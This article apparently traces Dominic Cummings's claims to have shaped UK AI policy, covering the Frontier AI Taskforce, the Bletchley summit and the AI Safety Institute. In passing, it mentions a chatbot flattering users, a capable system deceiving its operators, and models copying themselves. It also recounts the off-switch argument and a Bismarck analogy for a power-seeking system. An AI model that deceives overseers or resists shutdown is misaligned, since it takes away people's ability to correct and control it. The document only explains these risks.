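# Dominic Cummings's account of Britain's turn toward AI safety and the Frontier AI Taskforce

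## The people, the institutions and the dates

Dominic Cummings is a British political strategist who was chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in 2019 and 2020. In 2023, more than two years after he left, Rishi Sunak's government set up a team of researchers to test the most capable AI systems, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and turned the team into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Cummings says that he had tried to prepare No. 10 for advanced AI, that Johnson and his successor Liz Truss undid the work, and that Whitehall was failing on AI in early 2023. Other people have made claims on his behalf, and there are rival accounts of who drove the policy. ("No. 10" is the prime minister's office and its staff, at 10 Downing Street. "Whitehall" is the civil service and the central government departments.)

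### Cummings, and what an adviser can order

Cummings was born in Durham in 1971. He worked for the Conservative politician Michael Gove from 2007 to 2014, including most of Gove's time as education secretary. He then directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum. He became Johnson's chief adviser on 24 July 2019, the day Johnson took office, and resigned on 13 November 2020. Since then he has criticised the civil service and the governments that followed, much of the time in a paid newsletter on Substack.

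Cummings's job as the prime minister's chief adviser carried a lot of influence but very little formal power. A chief adviser is normally a "special adviser", a temporary civil servant whom a minister picks personally and who does not have to be politically impartial. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, special advisers may not authorise public spending, manage permanent civil servants or exercise the legal powers of ministers. They can pass on the prime minister's wishes, ask officials for papers, comment on drafts and recommend people for jobs. Officials tend to treat a chief adviser's request as the prime minister's own as long as they think the prime minister agrees with it.

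Spending follows a different process. A minister decides, the Treasury controls the sums, and the department's most senior official, the permanent secretary, answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends the money. So if an adviser says he "created" a unit or a budget, somebody else must have signed for it. His claim can still be true in the sense that it wouldn't have happened without him, but a signature on a document won't show whether that is the case.

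### Some terms

A *foundation model* is an AI system that is trained on a very large body of text, images or other data and can be used for many different tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so what it covers changes every few months. Officials knew the term was contested. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, applies it to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and to narrower systems that could do comparable harm.

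*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, Cummings calls the term poorly defined, and the Bletchley declaration does not use it. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A chatbot that flatters its users because its training rewarded their approval is mildly misaligned. It would be more serious if a much more capable system deceived its operators, and the Bletchley signatories were referring to this kind of problem when they wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

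An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, here especially for dangerous abilities. Testers might check whether a model can help a novice with a biological weapon, or whether it can copy itself to another computer on its own. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government said that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release.

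### March to November 2023

The UK government announced the Taskforce in March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its security and foreign policy strategy. The starting date is usually given as April 2023, including in the government's own later papers. In the March announcement, ministers pointed to ChatGPT and Google's Bard and said they would set up a "government-industry task force" to advance Britain's "sovereign capability" in foundation models, roughly the country's ability to have such systems without depending on others. The unit would advise ministers directly and report to the prime minister and the secretary of state at the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The announcement covered national capability and economic benefit but not safety.

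On 24 April the UK government announced the funding in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave what was now the Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million, on top of about £900 million already promised for a supercomputer and other computing power for AI research. They said they had modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Covid vaccines in 2020 outside normal procurement. Safety was now among the aims, and Donelan called it the greatest capability the country could develop, but largely because people would use AI if they trusted it. The government planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Matt Clifford, chair of the research funder ARIA, would advise Sunak and Donelan on the Taskforce's development while they looked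 for someone to chair it. Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, was among the outsiders who welcomed the funding.

The UK government named the chair on 18 June in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual *State of AI* report since 2018. As a technology investor, he was an awkward choice to test AI companies neutrally, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in firms that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The Taskforce would have the "agility and delegated authority" of the earlier Vaccine Taskforce, and Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

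By this point the Taskforce's main job for the coming months had become safety research ahead of a global summit that Britain would host later in the year. AI companies had committed to give it "early or priority access" to their models. The announcement no longer included public service pilots. The April and June statements are eight weeks apart, so the official turn towards safety came somewhere in late spring 2023. Anyone who claims to have caused that turn has to point to something they did in those weeks, or explain how earlier work led to it.

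On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) took that name and published its first progress report, written in Hogarth's voice. When he arrived in June, he wrote, a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April after Donelan recruited him. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of such experience combined, up from Rajkumar's three. This is a flattering way to count because it adds up careers and omits the number of people, but it is hard to dispute that the department started with one researcher.

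Yarin Gal of Oxford was to be research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge would help plan the research. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sat on the advisory board with the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The board also included Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior doctor who represented frontline users, and Clifford, the vice-chair. The Taskforce signed up outside groups for work it could not yet do alone. They included ARC Evals, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the security firm Trail of Bits. The No. 10 data science team, 10DS, was helping with computing power.

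Ollie Ilott, the official in charge, came from running the prime minister's domestic private office and had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. As a civil servant, he could direct staff in a way that a political adviser could not.

In the report, Hogarth wrote that AI companies had committed to "deep model access", but no law required them to provide it. The Taskforce was also less independent than the language of start-ups and delegated authority suggested. It was functionally part of DSIT and subject to the same Treasury controls as the department's other spending. DSIT's permanent secretary, as accounting officer, answered to Parliament for the Taskforce's money, and DSIT's ministers were accountable for the rest.

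The summit met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed the declaration, which was not binding (New Zealand joined a year later). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home according to their own circumstances.

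A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, reports that the companies agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models, and that the countries agreed to develop state-led evaluation "depending on their circumstances". Seven companies had published safety policies before the meeting. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair an international report on the state of the science, South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full one.

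Sunak closed the summit by making the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), announced in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Hogarth remained chair, the advisory board stayed on, and the Taskforce's researchers became the core of the staff. AISI had agreements to work with a new American counterpart and with Singapore. It would test models before and after release, carry out safety research and share what it learned with other governments, companies and the public. Its first evaluations were to cover misuse, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development; harm to society; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of human control.

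According to its founding paper, AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and had no responsibility for decisions to release one. The companies had promised the Taskforce access, but the UK government could say only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. The government undertook to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, if AISI could show that it still needed that much. Ministers had first announced the Taskforce to find uses for AI in public services and build national capability. That work went back to DSIT as ordinary policy functions, while AISI kept the safety research, which had not been in the March announcement.

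### From 2025 to December 2026

AISI continued after the government that created it left office. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, abolished DSIT and moved AISI into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

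Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce, which is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. It runs the government's whole AI strategy, with an emphasis on growth and public services, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, chairs the new Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce answers to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet. Its senior official is Ilott, the director of the 2023 unit, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, who had helped to establish AISI, stepped back at the end of September from her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer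 and the prime minister's AI adviser, and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The latest official step came on 30 November 2026, when AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026). De Zoete had been digital director of Vote Leave under Cummings. The directors wrote that the risks were growing, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained highly uncertain, and that present safety techniques had "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The same day Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that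 AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also pointed to £500 million in the Budget, which has to cover cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as AISI's testing.

### What there is to dispute

These dates and the formal responsibilities are undisputed, but credit is not. The dispute covers who raised the alarm about advanced AI inside government, and whether anyone in power acted on it. It also covers who designed the unit, with its outside chair, its line to the prime minister and its vaccine model, who staffed it when the department had only one frontier AI researcher to begin with, and who decided in spring 2023 to put public money and a summit behind safety. Different people may have done these things at different times. Cummings could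 have a good claim to credit for raising the alarm and none for the 2023 decision, or he could have influenced events through former colleagues who were still in or close to government after he left.

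## What Cummings says he did about AI in Johnson's No. 10

Cummings wrote about advanced AI in *On the referendum #31* (2019), a very long blog post that appeared in March of that year, four months before Johnson made him chief adviser. *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020), from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, recalls that critics later rebuked him for adding a reference to a SARS coronavirus to another post from the same month, so the date of the AI text needs some care. Early readers' responses support the early date. Some argued with him about AGI in the comments, and soon after the December 2019 election people who worried about AI risk were recommending the post to each other.

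### The March 2019 post

Cummings began with management. He thought governments mostly fail with new technology because they cannot change how they organise themselves. His main example of success was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. Six people started it, none of them an AI expert, and analysts were using its first algorithms against ISIS little more than six months later. His example of failure was British procurement, which he put at £250 billion a year.

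Cummings cited nuclear weapons as a warning. He wrote that false alarms had nearly started accidental wars, that almost nobody with real power paid attention, and that AI would make such crises faster and more confusing. He saw no reason to trust leaders with a new danger if they neglected one that experts already understood.

Cummings called himself "extremely non-expert but interested" on AGI, and he reported the disagreement over when it would arrive without taking a side. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Two physicists whom Cummings rated highly would have bet on it taking 50 to 80 years.

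Cummings was more willing to dispute estimates of how much would be spent on AI. OpenAI had calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. Another analyst assumed that nobody would spend more on a single AI experiment than the Manhattan Project's share of the American economy, about 1% of GDP. That came to roughly $200 billion, and somebody would reach it in five or six years if growth continued at the current rate. Cummings thought this ceiling was too low, because the Manhattan Project had never run short of money. He suggested that a better guide to what the American government would spend if it feared China was ahead was its defence spending at the height of the Cold War, which was at least five to eight times as much.

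In *On the referendum #31*, Cummings set out a dilemma about alignment and offered no solution. Secret, centralised laboratories leak, and he would have bet that China and Russia had already hacked DeepMind. Open development lets outsiders find the flaws, as it has with internet security, but it works by trial and error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the few people then working on alignment, had warned that anyone building something smarter than themselves has "to get it right on the first try". He gave the example of an off switch. The system must have one, want to keep it, let people press it, and preserve it when rewriting its own code. If Yudkowsky is right, trial and error won't work, so the open approach fails too.

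Few of his proposals were specific enough for a minister to approve. He wanted more resources for thinking about the risks of AI, a new institution with global reach (he called the UN "worse than useless" for this), and an alliance of technical people, political renegades and the public to force insiders to act. He also promised a separate post about a specific project. He did not propose that Britain set up a unit to test AI models or that companies give the government access to them, the two things that came to define the Taskforce in 2023. The Taskforce did resemble the type of organisation he admired, a small team that works outside the normal procurement rules and has support from the top.

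Cummings also recommended *AI nationalism*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, the investor who would chair the Taskforce four years later, in 2023. He evidently knew Hogarth's work, but that doesn't mean he had a hand in Hogarth's appointment.

### The T-shirt and the UN speech

In *Snippets 10*, a Substack post from March 2023, Cummings wrote that he went into No. 10 in July 2019 wearing a T-shirt he had picked up at OpenAI, hoping to get people thinking about how technology and politics affect each other. This is his own recollection from nearly four years later. Even if it is accurate, it is evidence only of what he was thinking about, not of any policy.

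On 24 September 2019, two months after arriving in No. 10, Johnson gave a speech about technology to the UN General Assembly. He asked whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for an ageing population or terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race. He wanted new technologies designed from the start for freedom, openness and pluralism, but he committed Britain to nothing on AGI. Technology was an odd subject for a prime minister in the middle of the Brexit crisis, and Cummings may well have encouraged it, but we can't tell from the speech alone.

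Cummings's stated reasons for taking the job are broader than AI. In *Why I went to No10 in summer 2019*, Cummings (2021) summarised them as a chance to improve "science, defence, Whitehall and more". In *Q&A*, a much longer account that he has revised over several years, he says he wanted the prime minister to treat strategic advantage in parts of science and technology as central to the job. He mentions AI there as one of several possible catastrophes, after weapons of mass destruction and biological engineering.

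### The advertisement

In January 2020 Cummings used his blog to invite applications to work in Downing Street. Civil Service World's *Cummings seeks "weirdos and misfits" to work in No.10* reported the seven categories of applicant at the time, from data scientists and economists to "weirdos and misfits with odd skills". The full text survives, so readers don't have to rely on his memory of it.

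In the advertisement, Cummings presented AI as a tool for improving government. He listed "Data science, AI and cognitive technologies" among five areas where he thought government could make large and easy gains. He wanted people who could program and would use machine learning, and he gave them papers to read on forecasting, chaotic systems, the spread of ideas and the frequency of wars. One of the two papers for economists was about economic reasoning and AI. He was also keen on "Seeing Rooms", control centres where ministers could see live data while making decisions. The advertisement does not mention AGI or alignment, although he had written about both ten months earlier.

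The limits on an adviser's power also constrained Cummings's recruiting. He had asked people to write to a Gmail address and warned that he would "bin" those who did not fit. The prime minister's spokesman soon said that the post only sought expressions of interest, and that the civil service would appoint its staff in the usual way. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the post's only tangible result was that No. 10 hired two men and quickly fired them over their extreme views.

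### The data science team

Cummings's claim about the team that became 10DS is stronger. He wrote in 2023 that he began building it in January 2020, when No. 10 had no cloud service and the prime minister's office had "worse tools than the average undergraduate". He said the team was "intended to help No10 deal with AI generally".

Other evidence supports the first half of this. Ben Warner, a data scientist who had worked with Cummings on the Leave campaign and the brother of Faculty's Marc Warner, joined No. 10 as a special adviser before the advertisement appeared. In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he dates his time there from 13 December 2019, the day after the election, to 18 May 2021.

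The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed 17 people for its article, including IT contractors, former government employees and members of Cummings's own team. They described a plan for a new unit in No. 10 that would devise policy from data and monitor departments' performance in real time. Warner wanted to link departments' separate records on households' education, income, benefits, migration, crime and health. Documents the Bureau obtained under the Freedom of Information Act connect the work to "levelling up", the government's plan to invest in poorer areas. The article is stronger evidence that the project was real because it is hostile to Cummings.

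There is much less evidence for the second half of the claim. The evidence that preparing for advanced AI was one of the team's purposes at the time is Cummings's own statement, made in the month that OpenAI released GPT-4. Everything the Bureau's sources described was data science for government, which means using software to answer the government's own questions, such as which departments are doing badly. Preparing for advanced AI means deciding what to do about systems that companies are building elsewhere, and a team could be very good at data science without ever working on that. Cummings could fairly answer that a prime minister would need people who understand machine learning when that problem arrived, and that No. 10 had hardly any before 2020. That is a sensible reason to want such a team.

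Cummings also made a larger claim about the team in a later speech, *What needs to change about the British government*, where he said he thinks it was "the West's first data science and AI team inside a Prime Minister's Office".

Covid took over within weeks. In *The best and worst of Cummings's online Q&A*, the Spectator diarist Steerpike reports on a question session that Cummings held for his subscribers in June 2021. According to Steerpike, Cummings named the data team among those who argued for a second lockdown in September 2020, but Johnson overruled them. So by Cummings's account, the team was advising the prime minister on the virus, in the largest decision of that autumn. Steerpike's selection from the session doesn't mention AGI, though it includes Cummings's praise for how seriously China takes advanced technology and his tip to young officials that whoever controls the data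 will gain power.

### What happened to the team

Cummings says that the team did "some great work", that Johnson marginalised it, and that Truss moved it out of the prime minister's office on her first day, in September 2022. He calls this "active vandalism" by two prime ministers.

The charge against Johnson is hard to test, because a team can lose influence without anybody writing it down, but the dates are consistent with it. Cummings left in November 2020 and Warner six months later, so the team had lost both its political patrons well before Johnson fell. The charge against Truss is more specific, since it includes a day and a change of office, but it too comes from Cummings. In his later speech, he instead blamed the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, which he said had spent five years trying to "vandalize" the team and close it down. Both versions could be true if officials worked against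 the team and prime ministers let them. The team survived, and in September 2023 it was helping the Taskforce.

### A wasted chance?

A week after Cummings left Downing Street, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism concluded that he had wasted his opportunity. It argued that the pandemic had given him a reason to centralise power and pool data that few people would resist, which reformers normally lack. On 12 March 2020 he met 22 technology companies at No. 10, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon. The government then relied on management consultants. In the autumn its contact-tracing service temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases because it was using Excel spreadsheets, months after somebody had warned No. 10 about this. The post of government chief digital officer, first advertised in September 2019, was still empty. Several technologists told the Bureau's partner,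 the magazine 1843, that they had turned down requests to help, some because of Brexit.

Some of this criticism is unfair to Cummings, and the Bureau conceded that government is too complex to blame everything on him. The criticism about recruitment is harder to answer, because his plan depended on attracting unusual technical talent and his reputation put some of that talent off.

In *Dominic Cummings*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Patel, Cummings said that he and Johnson had already fallen out over No. 10's basic priorities in the first week of January 2020, before Covid. By his account, he wanted No. 10 to focus on a few long-term problems instead of the daily news, while Johnson wanted to make peace with journalists after the fights of 2019. Cummings said that after the pandemic the government closed down much of what had worked, including sewage monitoring and the unit that bought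 the vaccines.

Cummings described the obstacles he met in government. He said officials showed his data scientists a project that had taken two and a half years, of which eight to twelve weeks was actual work and the rest was spent on emails about legal permission. He also said two parts of the security establishment argued for months over whether Google Docs or Microsoft Teams was easier for China and Russia to intercept, while No. 10 had no way to share files.

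I find this persuasive as an explanation of why he got less done than he hoped, but less helpful on AI. When he listed for Patel the "actually important things" that No. 10 should have been working on, he named science and technology, productivity, defence and procurement. AI may have been part of science and technology. His account of Covid both supports and weakens the explanation, because he says the crisis also let the prime minister override rules that normally stop everything, which is close to what the Bureau meant by an opportunity.

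### The research agency

ARIA, the research funder, is the best-documented project. In *On the referendum #31*, Cummings praised ARPA, the American defence agency whose funding helped produce the internet and personal computing, and complained that Whitehall had resisted learning from it for decades. The Conservative manifesto of November 2019, published four months after he became chief adviser, promised a new agency for high-risk, high-payoff research at arm's length from government. The March 2020 Budget set aside £800 million for it.

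In March 2021, after he had left No. 10, Cummings told a Commons committee that an ARPA-like agency had been one of his four conditions for joining Johnson, along with getting Brexit done, doubling the science budget and reforming Whitehall. Levant News' *Dominic Cummings calls for urgent inquiry into handling of covid crisis* says he was at the hearing to explain the rationale for the agency. The account of the conversation with Johnson is Cummings's own, but it fits well with the other events. He argued for the idea before he had power, the government adopted it while he was there, and MPs called him to explain it afterwards. Parliament passed the law creating ARIA in 2022.

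But this was a general science policy. Ministers founded ARIA to back risky research in any field, and the case for it did not depend on AGI.

### AGI in government policy

It is unclear whether Cummings got the government to do anything about AGI itself in 2019 or 2020. When he set out his record on AI in March 2023, he cited the T-shirt and the data team but did not mention a paper put to Johnson, a meeting about AGI or a decision that came out of one. He had every reason to mention any of these, since the point of the passage was that he had seen the problem coming and others had not. This does not prove that nothing happened, because some government papers from those years may still be closed and an adviser can do a lot by talking to people.

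The clearest statement on AGI from Johnson's government came in the National AI Strategy of September 2021, ten months after Cummings left. In it, ministers said they took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and they asked the Office for AI, a small policy unit, to coordinate an assessment of long-term safety across government. The passage was short, and the strategy was mostly about growth, skills and regulation. But it is some evidence against the simplest version of Cummings's story, in which interest in the subject left No. 10 when he did, because someone in Whitehall still cared enough to get it past ministers. Earlier work by Cummings or the people he had brought in may have led to the passage, but the strategy does not show who was responsible.

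## What Cummings said about AI policy under Sunak

By 2023 Cummings was commenting on AI policy from outside government. His main statement is a long passage on superintelligence and politics in *Snippets 10*, the post in which he recalled the OpenAI T-shirt. He published it in the week of 22 March 2023. Ministers had already announced the Taskforce on 13 March, and the government funded it about a month after the post, but Cummings did not mention it.

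### Bismarck and the state of Whitehall

Cummings began with Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, and described his career as if he had been a superintelligence, far more capable than the people around him. In 1862 the Prussian king was losing a constitutional fight with liberals, and an ally persuaded him to give Bismarck power. Experts assumed that others could constrain Bismarck or, if necessary, switch him off. Instead he pursued his own goal of increasing his power and rewrote the constitution that should have constrained him. When Patel later pointed out that switching him off had worked in the end, Cummings replied that Bismarck was human and got old. The comparison makes misalignment easy to picture and shows why a government under pressure might hand power to something it doesn't trust. But it is not evidence that AI systems will seek power, because Bismarck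 was already ambitious before he was appointed.

Cummings then explained why he expected the British government to do badly. People had been briefing Whitehall, including No. 10, for months, he wrote. Officials were hearing about unreleased systems that would have been very big news, and some wanted to act but could not get anything done. The few technical staff responsible had received no reinforcements, and the heads of the three leading companies (Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI) had mostly not told them what they really thought. By this account, Cummings was not the only person raising the alarm.

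He also thought Whitehall had too few people who understood the technology. Almost all the leading researchers worked for companies, and many technical staff had left public service in the previous two or three years, including "critical people in GCHQ". The government therefore lacked the expertise even to buy what it needed. He was largely right, as Hogarth found when he arrived in June.

Cummings gave Patel an example from 2020 of the difference one expert can make. At a meeting on biosecurity, officials assured him that various dangers were science fiction or ten years away. Cummings had brought a young neuroscientist whom the officials did not know, and he asked for the scientist's opinion at the end. The scientist said he had done nearly all of it himself in the lab in the past two or three years.

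The government had just announced that it might buy 3,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train large AI models. Cummings thought this was about thirty times too few. He suggested having a team urgently buy roughly 100,000, which he said would give No. 10 "some leverage". He did not say over whom, but presumably meant the AI companies.

Officials' default plan was to give the work to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Cummings wrote that serious people in the field thought the institute was actively damaging British AI. He did not name them, so the claim is hard to check.

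Above all, Cummings thought Whitehall could not act fast unless the prime minister found new money for AI and made it a top personal priority, which meant much more than saying so. He doubted that Sunak would do this, since Sunak faced several crises and had what Cummings called a joke of a Cabinet.

Cummings was vaguer about what a government should do once it was paying attention. He complained that people used "AI safety" for three different aims: stopping chatbots from offending anyone, preventing thousands or millions of deaths, and preventing the end of humanity. He wanted a new term for capabilities dangerous enough to monitor, whether or not experts agree that a system is AGI. This is close to the thinking behind the Taskforce's evaluations, but he did not propose a unit to do the monitoring, and he said it was tricky to discuss next steps in public.

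### His remedy and the Taskforce

Cummings thought Sunak could make only partial progress by copying what the government did with vaccines in 2020, hiring someone who reported to the prime minister, and making clear that people "better do what they say". Even then, he warned, other parts of Whitehall would slow the work down, as he said Matt Hancock, then health secretary, had done with vaccines.

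A story he told Patel about rapid Covid testing shows how much backing he had in mind. No. 10 brought in a former commander of the SAS, the special forces regiment, to work on the tests. Cummings and the cabinet secretary called in the officials responsible for procurement and personnel and told them to drop the normal rules. Everyone nodded, but a week later the commander said nothing had changed, so Cummings called the same officials back and threatened to have people fired.

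The Taskforce had some of these features but lacked others.

| Feature | Cummings in March 2023 | The Taskforce in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Someone hired for the job | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor |
| Reporting line | To the prime minister | To the prime minister and the technology secretary |
| Money | New money, no amount given | An initial £100 million |
| Normal rules | The prime minister makes officials give way | "Delegated authority", but the usual Treasury controls |
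| Computing power | About 100,000 GPUs, bought urgently | Help from 10DS and a share in planned supercomputers |
| Task | Not spelled out | Testing models and safety research |

The widest gap is over the rules, because the Frontier AI Taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government" but had to spend its money like any other part of DSIT. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, an article about the 2026 unit, mentions the vaccine team's ring-fenced budget, quick ministerial approvals and freedom to take risks. It attributes the team's success partly to clear targets, such as the number of doses delivered by a set date. A team that studies the dangers of AI has no such obvious measure of success, and Cummings did not address this difference.

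The resemblance shows some foresight about the design, though less than it appears to, and it does not show influence. The announcement of 13 March included the reporting line to the prime minister, and the vaccine model was already popular in government. *Mission Possible* (2023), a policy report, notes that the government had adopted the model for work on cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction, plans that ministers had announced in November 2022. An official who wanted to set up an urgent AI unit in spring 2023 could have chosen the same model without Cummings suggesting it.

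In the AI part of the post, Cummings recommends twelve Twitter accounts, all "at the edge of knowledge in different ways". One of them, @soundboy, belongs to Hogarth, whose work he had been recommending since 2019. Another belongs to Marc Warner of Faculty. Cummings was therefore publicly promoting Hogarth as someone to read three months before Sunak appointed him, but he did not suggest him for a job. Hogarth was also well known in the field without Cummings's help.

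### How the forecasts turned out

Cummings got his main forecast about the government wrong. He wrote that No. 10 had a small window in which to do something useful, had botched it so far and was unlikely to recover. Sunak put money into the Taskforce within weeks. Cummings could fairly say that his analysis still held, because he had said that action depended on the prime minister making AI a personal priority and providing new money, and Whitehall acted when Sunak did both. But he had plainly not expected Sunak to do so.

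Cummings was also too pessimistic about recruitment. By its second report, in October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce had tripled the capacity of its research team and had eleven partner organisations.

Cummings thought a purchase of 100,000 GPUs was unlikely, and he was right. The Taskforce instead supported the creation of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 GPUs and came fully into service only in 2025. The Taskforce may not have needed anything like 100,000, since testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and the companies had promised access to their models. That many GPUs would have made more sense if Britain had wanted to build frontier models itself.

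Cummings's predictions about the technology were more accurate than his predictions about the politics. He wrote that within three years there could be models "orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT4", and that governments would get further big shocks. The first claim can't be measured on any agreed scale, but by the autumn of 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, which was far beyond GPT-4's abilities.

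### Who created the Vaccine Taskforce?

Cummings would deserve some indirect credit for the AI unit if he had helped to invent the vaccine body that ministers copied. He told Patel that in March 2020 he and others said the normal system could not deal with vaccines and the government needed a completely different body. Johnson then told the person in charge to ignore British and EU procurement rules and the normal personnel procedures. Cummings compared this with the principle of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, that anyone responsible for a job must also have the authority to do it. He said that lots of people in Whitehall can veto a project but almost nobody has the authority to build one.

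Other people have at least as strong a claim. When Cummings gave evidence to MPs in March 2021, he named Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, and the cabinet secretary among those who had wanted to take vaccines away from the health department. The Cabinet Office now describes Vallance as "best known for his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce". Johnson gave the taskforce his authority, and Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it from May 2020 and led the effort to choose and buy the vaccines.

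These claims are mostly compatible, because conceiving the unit, getting the prime minister to back it and running it were different jobs. Cummings claims a share in the first two. As chief adviser he was well placed to help win Johnson's backing, but the evidence for how much he helped is largely his own testimony. Even if his share was large, he was one of several people who created the template, and somebody else still had to decide to use it for AI.

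Cummings said that after his team left, the Cabinet Office reimposed its personnel rules and the Treasury its spending rules, until the vaccine unit had lost all its exemptions. *Mission Possible* reports a similar complaint from Bingham, that a more insular approach, dominated by civil servants, had replaced hers. Cummings thinks this will happen to any such unit unless the prime minister keeps protecting it. AISI doesn't fit that theory well, because it has outlasted both Sunak and Starmer, though it changed its name and narrowed its focus under Starmer. It may have survived partly because it had fewer exemptions to lose.

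### The talks with Sunak

Cummings could also reach the prime minister more directly. He had wanted Sunak as chancellor in 2020, and after Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, the two discussed Cummings's return to No. 10. On 31 December 2023, the Sunday Times reported their secret meetings, and Cummings published his own account on 18 January 2024.

According to Cummings, the first conversation took place in 2022, just after Sunak took office. Sunak wanted a plan for governing and for beating Labour. Cummings said he might help if he could ensure urgent action on problems he considered critical: the state of Britain's nuclear weapons infrastructure, defences against natural and engineered pandemics, military procurement, "AI and other technological capabilities", and the central institutions of government, especially the Cabinet Office. Sunak turned this down and asked him to work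 secretly on politics and communication instead. He promised that Cummings could come to No. 10 and deal with his priorities after the election, but Cummings refused.

Cummings and Sunak did not speak again until July 2023, when they had much the same conversation and again failed to agree. Cummings says Sunak feared that openly bringing him back would drive MPs and the media mad, and Cummings accepted that it would.

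Downing Street sources told reporters that the two men had discussed politics and campaigning in broad terms and that nobody had offered Cummings a job. This partly matches Cummings's account, which says that Sunak wanted campaign help and that they made no deal. The accounts differ on how seriously the two men discussed Cummings's return to government, and nobody has published a record of the talks that would settle it.

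The first conversation was early enough to have influenced the Taskforce, and AI was on Cummings's list. But in his statement he mentions no proposal for a testing unit or a summit, and Sunak rejected the terms. The July conversation was too late, because the official turn towards safety came between April and June, when, on Cummings's own evidence, he was not talking to Sunak.

Cummings could still have reached Sunak through someone else. He praised Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, as one of the few people who understood what was wrong with Whitehall, but he did not say that the two of them had discussed AI.

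### His later verdicts

Cummings's later comments do not suggest that he saw the Taskforce as his own work, or as much of an achievement. In his interview with Patel, from around September 2023, when Hogarth's team had been working for about three months, he said that Sunak did not control the government or even No. 10. When Patel asked how much the intelligence agencies knew about AI, Cummings said "there just hasn't been a focus on AI". He added that politicians weren't really interested, so they would not order the agencies to investigate China's AI programme. Patel also asked whether a new government in five years would be too late, given that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI that could emulate a human in two or three years. Cummings said it could well be. He did not mention Hogarth, the Taskforce or the coming summit.

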